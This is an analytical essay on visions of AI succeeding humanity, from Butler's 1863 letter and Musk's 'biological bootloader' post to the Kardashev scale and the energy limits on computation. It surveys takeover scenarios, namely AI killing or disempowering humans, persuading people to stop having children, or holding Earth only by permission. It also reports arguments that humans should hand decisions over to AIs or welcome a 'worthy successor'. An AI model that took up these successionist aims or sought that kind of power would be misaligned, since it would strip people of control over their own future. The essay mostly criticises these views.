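# Cosmic visions of AI replacing humanity, and their place in AI policy

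## What the visions claim and where they come from

Cosmic visions of artificial intelligence are claims that place AI within the long-run development of life, energy use or intelligence in the universe. In many of them, humanity is an early stage and machines are a later one. The idea is more than 160 years old, and for most of that time the people who discussed it were essayists, a few scientists interested in the far future, and one or two roboticists. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk, the world's richest man, expressed a version of the idea on his social network X. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

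In Musk's metaphor, humanity is the bootloader for superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that runs when someone switches a computer on. It gets the machine ready for the main program, usually an operating system, and then stops. *The Silicon Man*, Arena's magazine essay on the metaphor, points out that the bootloader is not necessarily deleted once its work is over.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual task. The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in much the same way in 1965. He argued, in a passage that Kurzweil (2005) quotes at length in *The Six Epochs*, that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so such a machine would be better at it than people and could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence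 explosion". How explosive it would be depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and the answer doesn't follow from the definition. The argument also doesn't establish who would be in charge afterwards.

Musk had used the bootloader metaphor before. In August 2014 he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was unfortunately looking more probable. In April 2025 he repeated that this "increasingly appears" to be humanity's role, expressing neither regret nor pleasure. By October 2026 he was taking the role for granted and saying what would count as doing it well.

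Many readers took the new post as an endorsement of human replacement. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) collected several reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI understood Musk to be describing a successor species. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) offered a "rough translation" in which AI "tramples us all" on its way to colonising the universe.

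Musk's sentence supports less than that. He doesn't say in it that humans will die out or even lose control, and a bootloader can stay on a disk for years. In a podcast on 1 December 2026, he also said he wanted both humanity and AI to flourish, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but only because he didn't say in October what happens to the bootloader. I think the critics are right, though, that his October statement measures humanity's success by how far something else spreads.

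### Forecast, value judgement and prescription

Disputes about statements like Musk's tend to go in circles because people run three claims together:

- a forecast, that AI will take over from humanity;
- a value judgement, that this would be good;
- a prescription, that people should therefore build such AI, fund it or leave it unregulated.

At a birthday party for Musk in 2015, Google cofounder Larry Page argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution", as the physicist Max Tegmark remembers it and Landymore retells it in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Calling the step "natural" is a claim about where things are heading, and someone can accept that claim without agreeing that the step is "desirable".

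The oldest text in the tradition shows that someone can forecast machine supremacy without accepting the usual prescription to welcome it. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He expected them to treat people well, much as people treat horses and dogs, but he still called for an immediate "war to the death" against every machine.

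Small changes to the letter would isolate the other two claims. If Butler had sincerely admired these "glorious creatures" but thought that no engineer would ever manage to make one, he would have held only the value judgement. If he had neither expected nor wanted a takeover, but still pressed the colony to buy steam engines because its farmers needed them, he would have shared only the policy of an enthusiast for machine rule.

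The forecast supports a prescription only with at least two more premises: that the predicted outcome is good (or bad), and that what people do now affects it. The second is awkward for anyone who thinks succession is certain, because if AI will take over no matter what people do, the forecast gives no reason to hurry it along. It might still give reasons to care about how it happens.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro similarly distinguishes between what machines could do, will do and should do. Shapiro, a writer on AI who used to believe in replacement, still expects machines to surpass people at nearly everything that matters. But Shapiro argues that because people want to go on existing, nobody will make money from a replacement for humanity and no investor will back one. This is a decent argument against a deliberate handover, but a much weaker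 one against a gradual handover, in which people delegate a little more each year and nobody ever invests in replacement itself. Shapiro raises this objection too, but answers only that it is unconvincing.

Critics, as much as enthusiasts, need to distinguish what might happen from what should. Torres, in a piece whose title asks about war, sketches how a transition to AI rule might unfold and labels the scenario a hypothesis, not advice. A reader who ignored that label would mistake the warning for a call to arms.

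The Arena essay tries to derive a value from facts. It welcomes the bootloader role and suggests that this may even be the meaning of human life. The essay argues that a finch's curved beak has the purpose of cracking nuts, though nobody designed it, because the need to crack nuts explains why such beaks exist. In the same way, it claims, humans have the purpose of building superintelligence, since this will be the most consequential thing they ever do.

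The analogy fails because finches have those beaks as a result of ancestors with slightly better beaks eating more and leaving more offspring. No human ancestor left more offspring by building a superintelligence, so building one can't explain why humans exist, however large its consequences. Even a real purpose need not be worth having. The essay cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick in which people discover that aliens bred them for food. They would know what they were for, but hardly anyone would embrace it. The essay replies that building superintelligence meets demands that being food does not, including cosmic scale and a personal connection, which exists because developers train AI on the whole written record of humanity. That may be true, but the argument then depends on those features and no longer on the analogy with the finch's beak.

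### From Butler to Lovelock

Butler's letter was new in drawing on Darwin, who had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier. Butler writes that plants followed minerals, animals followed plants, and a "mechanical kingdom" is now following the animals, with usefulness to people playing the part that natural selection plays elsewhere. He is half joking, as when he imagines humanity longing for a fertile union between two steam engines. He argues more seriously that the machines would be kind because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

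In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their organs with machinery, linking their minds together and spreading through the cold space between the planets, where they would do better with no organic matter in them. These successors are altered humans, not AI. Bernal thought a scientific minority might in effect become a new species and leave the Earth to everyone else, perhaps as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants never notice that they live in one. Bernal gave this or a similar outcome about an even chance, and mentioned a nastier alternative in which the better-organised beings reduce the others' numbers in self-defence. The book opens by separating "the future of desire" from "the future of fate" and complaining that human reason has never learnt to tell them apart.

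In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin argued that evolution moves toward greater complexity and consciousness. He thought it was now drawing humanity together across the planet into a collective consciousness, which he called the noosphere, and would end in a mystical convergence, the Omega Point. EBSCO's *Teilhard de Chardin Attempts to Reconcile Religion and Evolution* presents the Omega Point as part of an effort to fit evolution and theology together. In Teilhard's vision, humanity is not replaced. Later writers kept the idea that evolution has an upward direction but mostly dropped the theology.

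The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined the successors as artificial minds in the modern sense. *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have usurped it. In his account, genes built humans, humans built up a culture of knowledge outside their genes, and that knowledge will no longer need human bodies to carry it once machines can maintain and improve themselves. Moravec also tried to date this. The retina's output cells deliver about a million results ten times a second, and a computer needs at least a hundred instructions to match each result, which makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, used a factor in between, 10,000, and arrived at ten trillion instructions a second. Computing had been getting a thousand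 times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach the brain's power in a little over twenty years, and a personal computer in forty.

Moravec openly chose the factor of 10,000 as a compromise, and raw computing power is not a mind. Still, the estimate turned a prophecy into something people could check. Moravec also proposed that a person could join the successors, rather than just watch them, by having a robot surgeon copy their brain layer by layer into a computer.

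That merger is central to the vision of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) opens with "The Six Epochs", which divides the history of the universe into stages: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally an epoch in which "the universe wakes up" as intelligence spreads outward and reorganises matter for computation. Kurzweil added the idea of a single accelerating curve running through all six. He also denied that humanity would disappear, arguing that the result would be "still human" while transcending its biological roots, though whether that is true depends on how broadly "human" is defined.

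An extract from Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), published in Scientific American as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, sorts life into three stages by how much of itself it can design. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, evolves both its bodies and its behaviour. Life 2.0, meaning humans, evolves its bodies but designs much of its behaviour through learning. Life 3.0 would design both, and could spread through a largely lifeless cosmos until the universe would "wake up fully". The scheme is tidy partly because Tegmark defines life as any process that can retain its complexity and replicate, so a self-copying machine counts as alive by definition. It follows easily that AI could be the next stage of life, but not that AI will displace the previous stage, and the extract doesn't claim that it does.

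James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth habitable, used climate to answer Butler's question about kindness. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock (2020) expects self-designed electronic beings to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He expects them to keep the peace, at least at first, because they too need a cool planet and organic life keeps it cool. Humans can then look forward to a "peaceful retirement", in which the machines might keep them as exhibits. Lovelock also held that humanity must be the first intelligence in the universe, because any earlier one would have built cyborgs and astronomers would see them everywhere. A gloomier possible explanation for why astronomers see none is that civilisations never get far enough to build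 them.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) argues that visions like Moravec's and Kurzweil's follow the plot of Jewish and Christian end-times stories: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials and then paradise. Thelot concludes that the accompanying warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. The resemblance is real, and Teilhard's vision is openly religious. But a forecast can resemble a religious story and still come true, and assessing it requires evidence about the machines themselves.

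### From speculation to dispute

According to Shapiro, computers were learning to think better than people by November 2026, and humans' last protection was that machines still needed people to design, build and maintain them. In 1863, Butler based the hope that machines would treat humans kindly on this same dependence, but Shapiro sees nothing that prevents machines from outgrowing it. Musk expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*.

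Butler had only a letters page, but the people who talk this way now also have the means to act. Musk's companies have broken ground in Texas on a chip factory called Terafab, and Mother Jones reports that its website refers to becoming "a galactic civilization". A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, urges people to build AI as fast as possible, partly on thermodynamic grounds. In November 2026, the US government approved one million data-centre satellites.

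## What "replacing humanity" can mean

Musk's post about the bootloader left open what happens to people once superintelligence is running. At least five outcomes would fit it, and writers on all sides describe most of them as AI replacing humanity:

- violent extinction, in which AI systems, or people using them, kill everyone;
- peaceful dying out, in which people stop having children and the last humans die of ordinary causes while AI carries on;
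- disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer decide how the world is run;
- transformation, in which people become digital minds or merge with machines until they differ too much from today's humans to count as human;
- coexistence, in which humans go on running their own affairs while AI does most of the expanding into space.

Violent extinction could happen without hatred if an AI killed everyone to take the land and energy they were using. Transformation ends the species only if everyone takes part, or if those who don't later die out for some other reason.

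Disempowerment can be voluntary, and some people recommend it. *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, sets out how they think humanity should handle the arrival of superintelligence. Torres describes it as a future in which people willingly hand power to AIs they trust, and those AIs build a utopia and then extend it to the stars. In an online discussion of the scenario, one of its authors wrote that by that stage "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", but conceded that AIs with good enough philosophical judgement may be very hard to make. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned and well tested.

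Such a handover counts as disempowerment if people can't reverse it. Voters who can dismiss a government still decide how their country is run, even if they never read a bill. They would lose that power if they could never dismiss the government, however well it treated them.

Coexistence can turn into disempowerment in the same way. The residents of Bernal's human zoo would believe that they ran their own lives, but the keepers would be in charge. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that humans should want it to take over the future. He finds the idea of coexistence comic. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #154*, reprints an exchange that began with a post about self-copying probes soon filling space. Faggella joked that 99% of readers would assume that Earth still belonged to humans, with AI making them sandwiches forever. Coexistence does face a real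 difficulty, because humans have no obvious way to make an AI that commands the resources of many stars respect a border.

### Altman's merge

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a well-known case for transformation in "The Merge", a 2017 blog post. He argued that two species will clash if both want to be dominant and only one can be. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) quotes his remedy, "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and his conclusion that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Without a merge, Altman thought, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree. He described that outcome as failure, but in 2026 Musk gave it as his condition for success.

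The argument that humans and AI must merge to be on one team is weak. People can care about one another, and about their dogs, without becoming a single organism. A superintelligence that cared about human welfare would already be on the team, and it isn't clear why merging with one that didn't care would make it start. Altman also assumed that AI will want to dominate, and if it doesn't, there is no conflict for a merge to resolve.

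It is also unclear what counts as a merge. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, the essay allows for electrodes in the brain, but also for everyone just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Truthdig reasonably objects that someone whose best friend is a chatbot hasn't merged with anything. That kind of merge also wouldn't replace anyone. In 2016 Altman had told The New Yorker that he would love "the full-on-crazy version", in which people upload their brains to the cloud. If everyone did that, no biological humans would be left. In the essay, Altman believed that the merge had already begun, because phones were telling people what to do and social media feeds were determining how they felt. He added that it probably couldn't be stopped, in a passage that the Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024) quotes at length.

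In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, compares this with Altman's earlier remarks and finds it hard to believe. But the statements are consistent if Altman thinks people would survive the merge and so doesn't consider it replacement. The investment so far has been in modest forms of merging. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI led a funding round for Merge Labs, Altman's start-up for brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine. Torres notes that some people with Parkinson's disease already have electrodes in their brains, and nobody doubts that they are human.

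*Humanity's Next Leap* presents merging as a defence against disempowerment, which is a different reason for doing it. The paper argues that without some fusion of people and machines, it is hard to imagine how humans could keep collective control of the world. This defence would work best if the human part of each merged being still made the decisions. If the machine part did nearly all the thinking, humans might lose control anyway.

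Torres predicts that technology billionaires would never let the masses join them in merging. That is a guess about motives, but a partial merge would be a problem whatever its cause, because merged and unmerged people would be two groups of very unequal power who wanted the same planet. Altman proposed merging to avoid that conflict.

### Four hard cases

"Humanity" can mean the human species, particular people, their line of descent, or human control over events. Ordinarily all four continue together, so nobody has to say which one they mean, but advanced technology could allow some to continue without the others.

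Suppose everyone freely chooses to upload, leaving a detailed software copy of each brain running on a computer and no living bodies. *Homo sapiens* has died out, so digital beings have replaced humanity in the biological sense. Whether they have also replaced the individual people depends on whether a person can survive as a copy. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that nobody can. Anyone could duplicate an upload, and if one copy were in France and another in China, the same self would be in two places at once. Torres considers this incoherent and concludes that people might upload their minds but never themselves. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres cites, regards uploading as an expensive form of suicide. The investor Peter Thiel wants technology to transform people radically, but he too has said he would rather keep his body than have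 a program simulate him.

The duplication argument doesn't fully support Torres's conclusion. In principle, someone could also copy a living body atom by atom, and that possibility doesn't stop anyone from being themselves now. The argument shows that two separate copies can't both be the original person, but it leaves open whether a single copy would be. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that continuity of memory and character is what matters in survival, not strict identity. If he was right, uploading could preserve most of what people want when they want to go on living. Pigliucci's view implies instead that the uploads would be different people with the memories of the dead.

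Replacing a brain one neuron at a time avoids the problem of the copy, because there are never two candidates for being the patient. In this hypothetical operation, a surgeon swaps each of the roughly 86 billion neurons for an artificial part that does the same job, while the patient stays awake and talks. No single swap looks any more like a death than fitting a cochlear implant does. Torres distinguishes technologies that enhance people as humans from technologies that turn them into something else, but nobody could say at which neuron this operation changed from the first kind to the second.

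Asking the patient wouldn't show whether any experience remains, because if the new parts do the same job as the old ones, the patient will report feeling fine either way. If consciousness depends on what neurons do, the patient has survived and nothing has replaced them, but if it depends on living tissue, the person has faded away without anyone noticing. The species might continue in either case, because a patient who had only their brain replaced could still have children with ordinary brains. It would end only if people also replaced their bodies or stopped having children.

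If birth rates fall to zero while AI thrives, humanity has certainly ended, and it might continue only in the sense that AI is its descendant. In a talk that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, the AI researcher Rich Sutton borrowed Moravec's description of future machines as "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". If that is right, AI follows humanity roughly as children follow their parents, though it inherits what people wrote and built, not their biology. Whether AI has *replaced* humanity also depends on why the births stopped. If people stopped having children for reasons of their own, AI has merely outlived them. But AI has displaced them, without killing anyone, if they stopped because they preferred AI companions or because an AI persuaded them that having children is wrong.

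In the last case, humans live well on Earth while AI holds the rest of the galaxy. AI has replaced nobody here, because the species continues, people have descendants, and no humans lived elsewhere to be displaced. Humans have lost only a future they might have had, although someone who judges a civilisation by its share of the universe would consider that an enormous loss. It matters more who decides. If the AI could take Earth whenever it liked and humans could not stop it, they would be disempowered, however comfortably they lived, because they would keep the planet only with the AI's permission.

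Some philosophers define "humanity" or "human" broadly enough to include non-biological successors. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence that had killed every human being. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. So two people can agree that humanity must not go extinct even if one looks forward to a world without biological humans and the other dreads it.

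### When extinction would be bad

In 2025 Torres sorted philosophical views of extinction into three families by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe is worse the larger the share of humanity it kills, but they disagree about how to judge one that kills everyone.

On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. If everyone freely chose to have no children and the last generation lived out its days contentedly, nothing bad would have happened. On further-loss views, extinction is worse than that because it also removes everything that would have come afterwards, such as future happiness, art or scientific discovery. Even voluntary extinction would then be bad, an implication the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted when he called a universal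 refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On pro-extinctionist views, things improve once nobody is left, for instance because human suffering has ended. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing people to bring this about, and David Benatar, one of the best known, would permit only voluntary childlessness.

Nearly all of these philosophers would therefore condemn violent extinction by AI, but they would disagree about a peaceful dying out. Further-loss theorists would also have to consider what the surviving AI experienced. All of the value they care about might be lost if the AI felt nothing, but much of it might outlast humanity if the AI had experiences worth having. The moral case for an AI successor depends on the possibility that it would have such experiences.

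Torres leans toward equivalence, with some sympathy for further-loss views. If everyone freely chose to be uploaded and nobody suffered, an equivalence theorist would have little to object to, even if Pigliucci is right that uploading kills. So Torres's opposition to a digital future must rest mainly on the claim that most people wouldn't have chosen it, or on objections that go beyond equivalence.

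*Unpicking Extinction* offers a reason for caution that doesn't depend on which family is right. Extinction is irreversible, so the default should be to delay it and keep other options open. For example, if everyone were uploaded and the uploads turned out to have no experiences, no living person would remain to correct the mistake.

### The dispute over "AI successionism"

The belief that AI should replace people is usually called AI successionism. Sigal Samuel of Vox defines its adherents as people who think that AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and that humans should hand the world over to it, even if they go extinct as a result. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses a broader definition, which includes ideologies that present replacement as "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". The word "inevitable" extends the definition to people who merely expect replacement and accept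 it.

*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), published on 6 October 2026, the day after Musk's post, objects to the label. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism because they don't want autonomous machines to displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island". They want to become the successors themselves, through radical enhancement or uploading. Torres argues that our species would still die out, because the resulting posthumans would run everything and have no use for ordinary humans, who would still be using up resources. Torres concludes that readers who hear only about AI successionism will miss this second, more popular route to extinction. Torres calls supporters of either route pro-extinctionists and places most of them under TESCREAL, an acronym for seven linked ideologies.

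The evidence is strongest for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Torres quotes him as suggesting that future digital people might clear humans off the Earth and "leave the entire place as a park". Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* also cites a 2024 report from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, which states that failing to ever build smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". That statement shows that opponents of an AI takeover may still want minds greater than human ones, but not that they want biological humans gone.

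Torres also lists Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, among the pro-extinctionists, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Amodei has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that humanity should die out.

That classification relies on a forecast. Torres separates a "coexistence view", on which posthumans and humans share the future, from a "replacement view", on which posthumans take humanity's place, and argues that coexistence would never last. If that is correct, people who hope for coexistence are badly wrong about what will happen, but it doesn't mean they want extinction. The pro-extinctionist label also fits poorly with Torres's own three families. Transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond human limits, typically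 hold that extinction would be a colossal loss, which makes them further-loss theorists. They look like pro-extinctionists only if "human" means *Homo sapiens* alone.

The forecast that biological humans would die out is plausible but far from certain. People look after elderly relatives and nature reserves that earn them nothing, so posthumans might look after humans they had no use for. But humans have also wiped out many species unintentionally by taking over their habitats, and posthumans could do the same to humans. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres writes that the biological species would "almost certainly" die out even if companies succeeded in aligning superintelligence with the TESCREAL worldview. The argument from uselessness doesn't support that much confidence. Torres is right, though, that a journalist who asks a technology executive only whether AI should replace people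 can get an honest "no" from someone who hopes all biological people will be gone within a century.

Defenders of transformation can reply that the two routes differ morally even if both end with no biological humans. A village can empty because its people moved to the city or because an army drove them out, but only the army has wronged anyone. Someone who chooses to change and keeps their memories and attachments may have lost nothing they cared about, whereas someone replaced by a rival loses everything and has no say in it.

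This is a good reply as long as the choice is free, which requires that staying human remain a decent option for people who refuse. Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that those who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If Kurzweil is right, many people would upgrade because refusing had become unbearable, and their consent would count for much less. Torres believes that almost none of the 8.3 billion people alive want digital beings to take over. Even if far more people want it than Torres thinks, they can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

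Consent to uploading also depends on whether people survive it, which is unresolved. If Pigliucci is right, people who agree to upload because they expect to wake up inside the computer will die instead, which they never agreed to.

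## The Kardashev scale: ranking civilisations by energy use

People who judge a civilisation by its share of the universe often use the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses power at the level of a planet, Type II at the level of a star and Type III at the level of a galaxy. Musk has repeatedly said he wants humanity to reach at least Type II, and the idea has become trendy in the technology industry, according to Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?*

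### Senders and listeners

The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced the three types in 1964, in a five-page paper on how extraterrestrial civilisations might transmit information. He wanted to estimate how powerful a radio signal would have to be for ordinary telescopes on Earth to detect it. A signal sent in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so a sender a thousand times farther away needs a million times the power. Across a galaxy, that comes to far more than anyone on Earth could supply. Kardashev therefore sorted civilisations by the power available to them:

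- Type I has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" and uses about 4×10¹² watts (a 4 followed by twelve zeros);
- Type II can harness the energy of its own star, for instance by surrounding it with solar collectors in a "Dyson sphere", and uses about 4×10²⁶ watts;
- Type III commands energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4×10³⁷ watts.

Nielsen (2014) points out in *What Kardashev Really Said* that Type II and III civilisations could send signals in this scheme, while Type I civilisations, including humanity, could only listen. Kardashev did not claim that the senders were wiser or better, and he called his estimates "of no more than a tentative nature". Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, told Space.com for *The Kardashev scale* that Kardashev's choice of easily visualised comparisons was almost a publicity stunt.

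By Kardashev's definition, humanity was at or near Type I in 1964 and has since gone well past it. Most people who use the scale today believe that humanity has not yet reached Type I, because they use a later definition. In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan proposed dividing the types into tenths and set Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, 2,500 times Kardashev's figure. The physicist Michio Kaku later described a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the sunlight striking its planet. For the Earth, that is about 1.74×10¹⁷ watts (Ćirković 2016), more than 40,000 times Kardashev's figure.

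Sagan's figure of 10¹⁶ watts has largely replaced Kardashev's original and is often attributed to him. The website Centauri Dreams published Nielsen's correction in 2014, but *Toward Kardashev Type I*, which the site published in 2022, still attributed Sagan's figure to Kardashev.

### Sagan's formula

Sagan described his steps in words, and later writers turned them into a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

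Here P is a civilisation's power in watts, and log₁₀ P is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give P. Multiplying a civilisation's power by ten therefore always adds 0.1 to its score. A score of zero corresponds to a million watts, about as much heat as ten thousand people give off at rest.

Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules, or 6×10²⁰ joules. Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives 1.9×10¹³ watts. The base-10 logarithm of that is about 13.3, so humanity's score is (13.3 − 6) / 10, or 0.73.

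| | Power (watts) | K |
|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's Type I | 4×10¹² | 0.66 |
| World energy supply in 2025 | 1.9×10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7×10¹⁷ | 1.12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8×10²⁶ | 2.06 |
| Kardashev's Type III | 4×10³⁷ | 3.16 |

The score is easy to misread because it is logarithmic. Humanity uses 0.2% of the power that Type I requires. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) describes humanity as three-quarters of the way to Type I, which is true of the score but not of the power used.

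Kardashev's descriptions of the types can also differ from the numerical scores. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, as Ćirković notes. A civilisation that captured all the light from a star a thousandth as bright as the Sun would be Type II by Kardashev's description, but would score only 1.76.

### How far off the higher types are

If humanity's energy use grew by 2% a year, it would double about every 35 years. Type I needs 500 times today's power, which would take about nine doublings, or 314 years. Type II, at 10²⁶ watts, needs five trillion times today's power, which would take about 42 doublings, or 1,480 years.

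The assumed rate is close to the historical average, which *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts at 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. Growth has been slower recently. Rice University reports 1.7% for energy supply in 2025, and OGN News' *Solar leads global energy demand growth in 2025, followed by gas* cites an International Energy Agency figure of 1.3% for demand. At 1.3%, Type I is about 480 years away and Type II about 2,260.

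These are calculations about compound growth, not forecasts. If the 2% annual growth continued, humanity would command the power of a galaxy, 10³⁶ watts, in about 2,600 years, but light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long such growth could last. If a civilisation fills a sphere of stars, its power increases with the cube of the radius, so 2% more power requires a radius about two-thirds of a per cent larger. Once the radius reaches 150 light-years, increasing it by that percentage every year means expanding at the speed of light, so growth has to slow down from then on, however good the technology is.

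Nachtrieb and Smith are more interested in what happens if AI speeds up growth. They estimate that data centres' electricity demand has lately grown by 15% a year, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* gives 17% for 2025. They calculate that if all human energy use grew by 15% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 200 years. Starting instead from the data centres' own consumption in 2024 adds only about 40 years, because exponential growth soon makes up for a smaller starting point.

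Growth of 15% a year for two centuries is much harder to believe. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow AI's growth, including electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of human-written text for training. They conclude that if the growth continues, collecting solar power in space is the obvious next step. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which stands to gain from that, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

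SpaceX wants its newly licensed satellite constellation to help make humanity a Type II civilisation, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. SpaceX's *Starmind* lists an average power of 120 kilowatts and a peak of 150 for the computing equipment on each satellite. At the average, one million satellites would use 120 gigawatts (1.2×10¹¹ watts), which matches the total in Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). The Sun puts out 3.8×10²⁶ watts, so the constellation would use about one part in three quadrillion of the Sun's output.

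The satellites would raise humanity's score on Sagan's formula by about 0.0003, from 0.7301 to 0.7304. Ordinary growth in energy supply raised it by about 0.0007 in 2025 alone. Reaching Type I would take 83 billion such satellites. The project is still huge by the standards of the computing industry, since the constellation would use two and a half times as much power as all the world's data centres did in 2024, which Sharma puts at about 47 gigawatts on average.

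### From energy to computation

Computers need energy, which connects the Kardashev scale to AI. The amount of computation possible per joule depends on the hardware, but physics sets an upper limit for ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. Before the erasure, the memory cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state. The cell has become more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become more disorderly, which they do by absorbing heat. At room temperature the minimum is 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

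Landauer's limit applies only to irreversible operations, which discard information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the output doesn't show which of the other three combinations went in. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards. It could in principle use less energy than the limit, but it would have to work slowly. Logic gates in existing chips typically release about 100,000 times the minimum energy, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026).

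Sharma combines energy and efficiency in one formula, C = f P η. A civilisation's computing rate C is its total power P, times the fraction f it devotes to computing, times the number of operations η it gets from each joule. Sharma sets η at a trillion operations per joule. This is about a quarter of the advertised peak of a leading 2024 AI chip on training work, which allows for cooling, moving data and idle time.

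To make the results easier to picture, Sharma divides them by the processing rate of a human brain, which he takes to be 10¹⁶ operations a second. If humanity put all its present energy into computing, it could run about two billion brain-equivalents. A Type I civilisation could run a trillion, and a Type II civilisation about 4×10²². More realistically, a Type I civilisation that used 1% of its energy for computing would have ten billion, about one for each person.

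Published estimates of the brain's processing rate range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on which events in a neuron count as operations. Sharma estimates that, with the other unknowns, the results could be off by a factor of 30 to 100. He also stresses that a brain-equivalent is a unit of hardware and doesn't imply a mind. The world's AI hardware in 2024 came to between 100,000 and ten million brain-equivalents, but nobody would claim that it did the work of ten million people.

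Efficiency matters as much as energy in Sharma's formula. A civilisation with humanity's present power and a thousand times today's efficiency would compute twice as much as a Type I civilisation with today's hardware. Yet it would score only 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, compared with 1.00 for the Type I civilisation. Such efficiency is physically possible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and, on Sharma's central estimate, performs 500 trillion operations per joule, 500 times his figure for machines.

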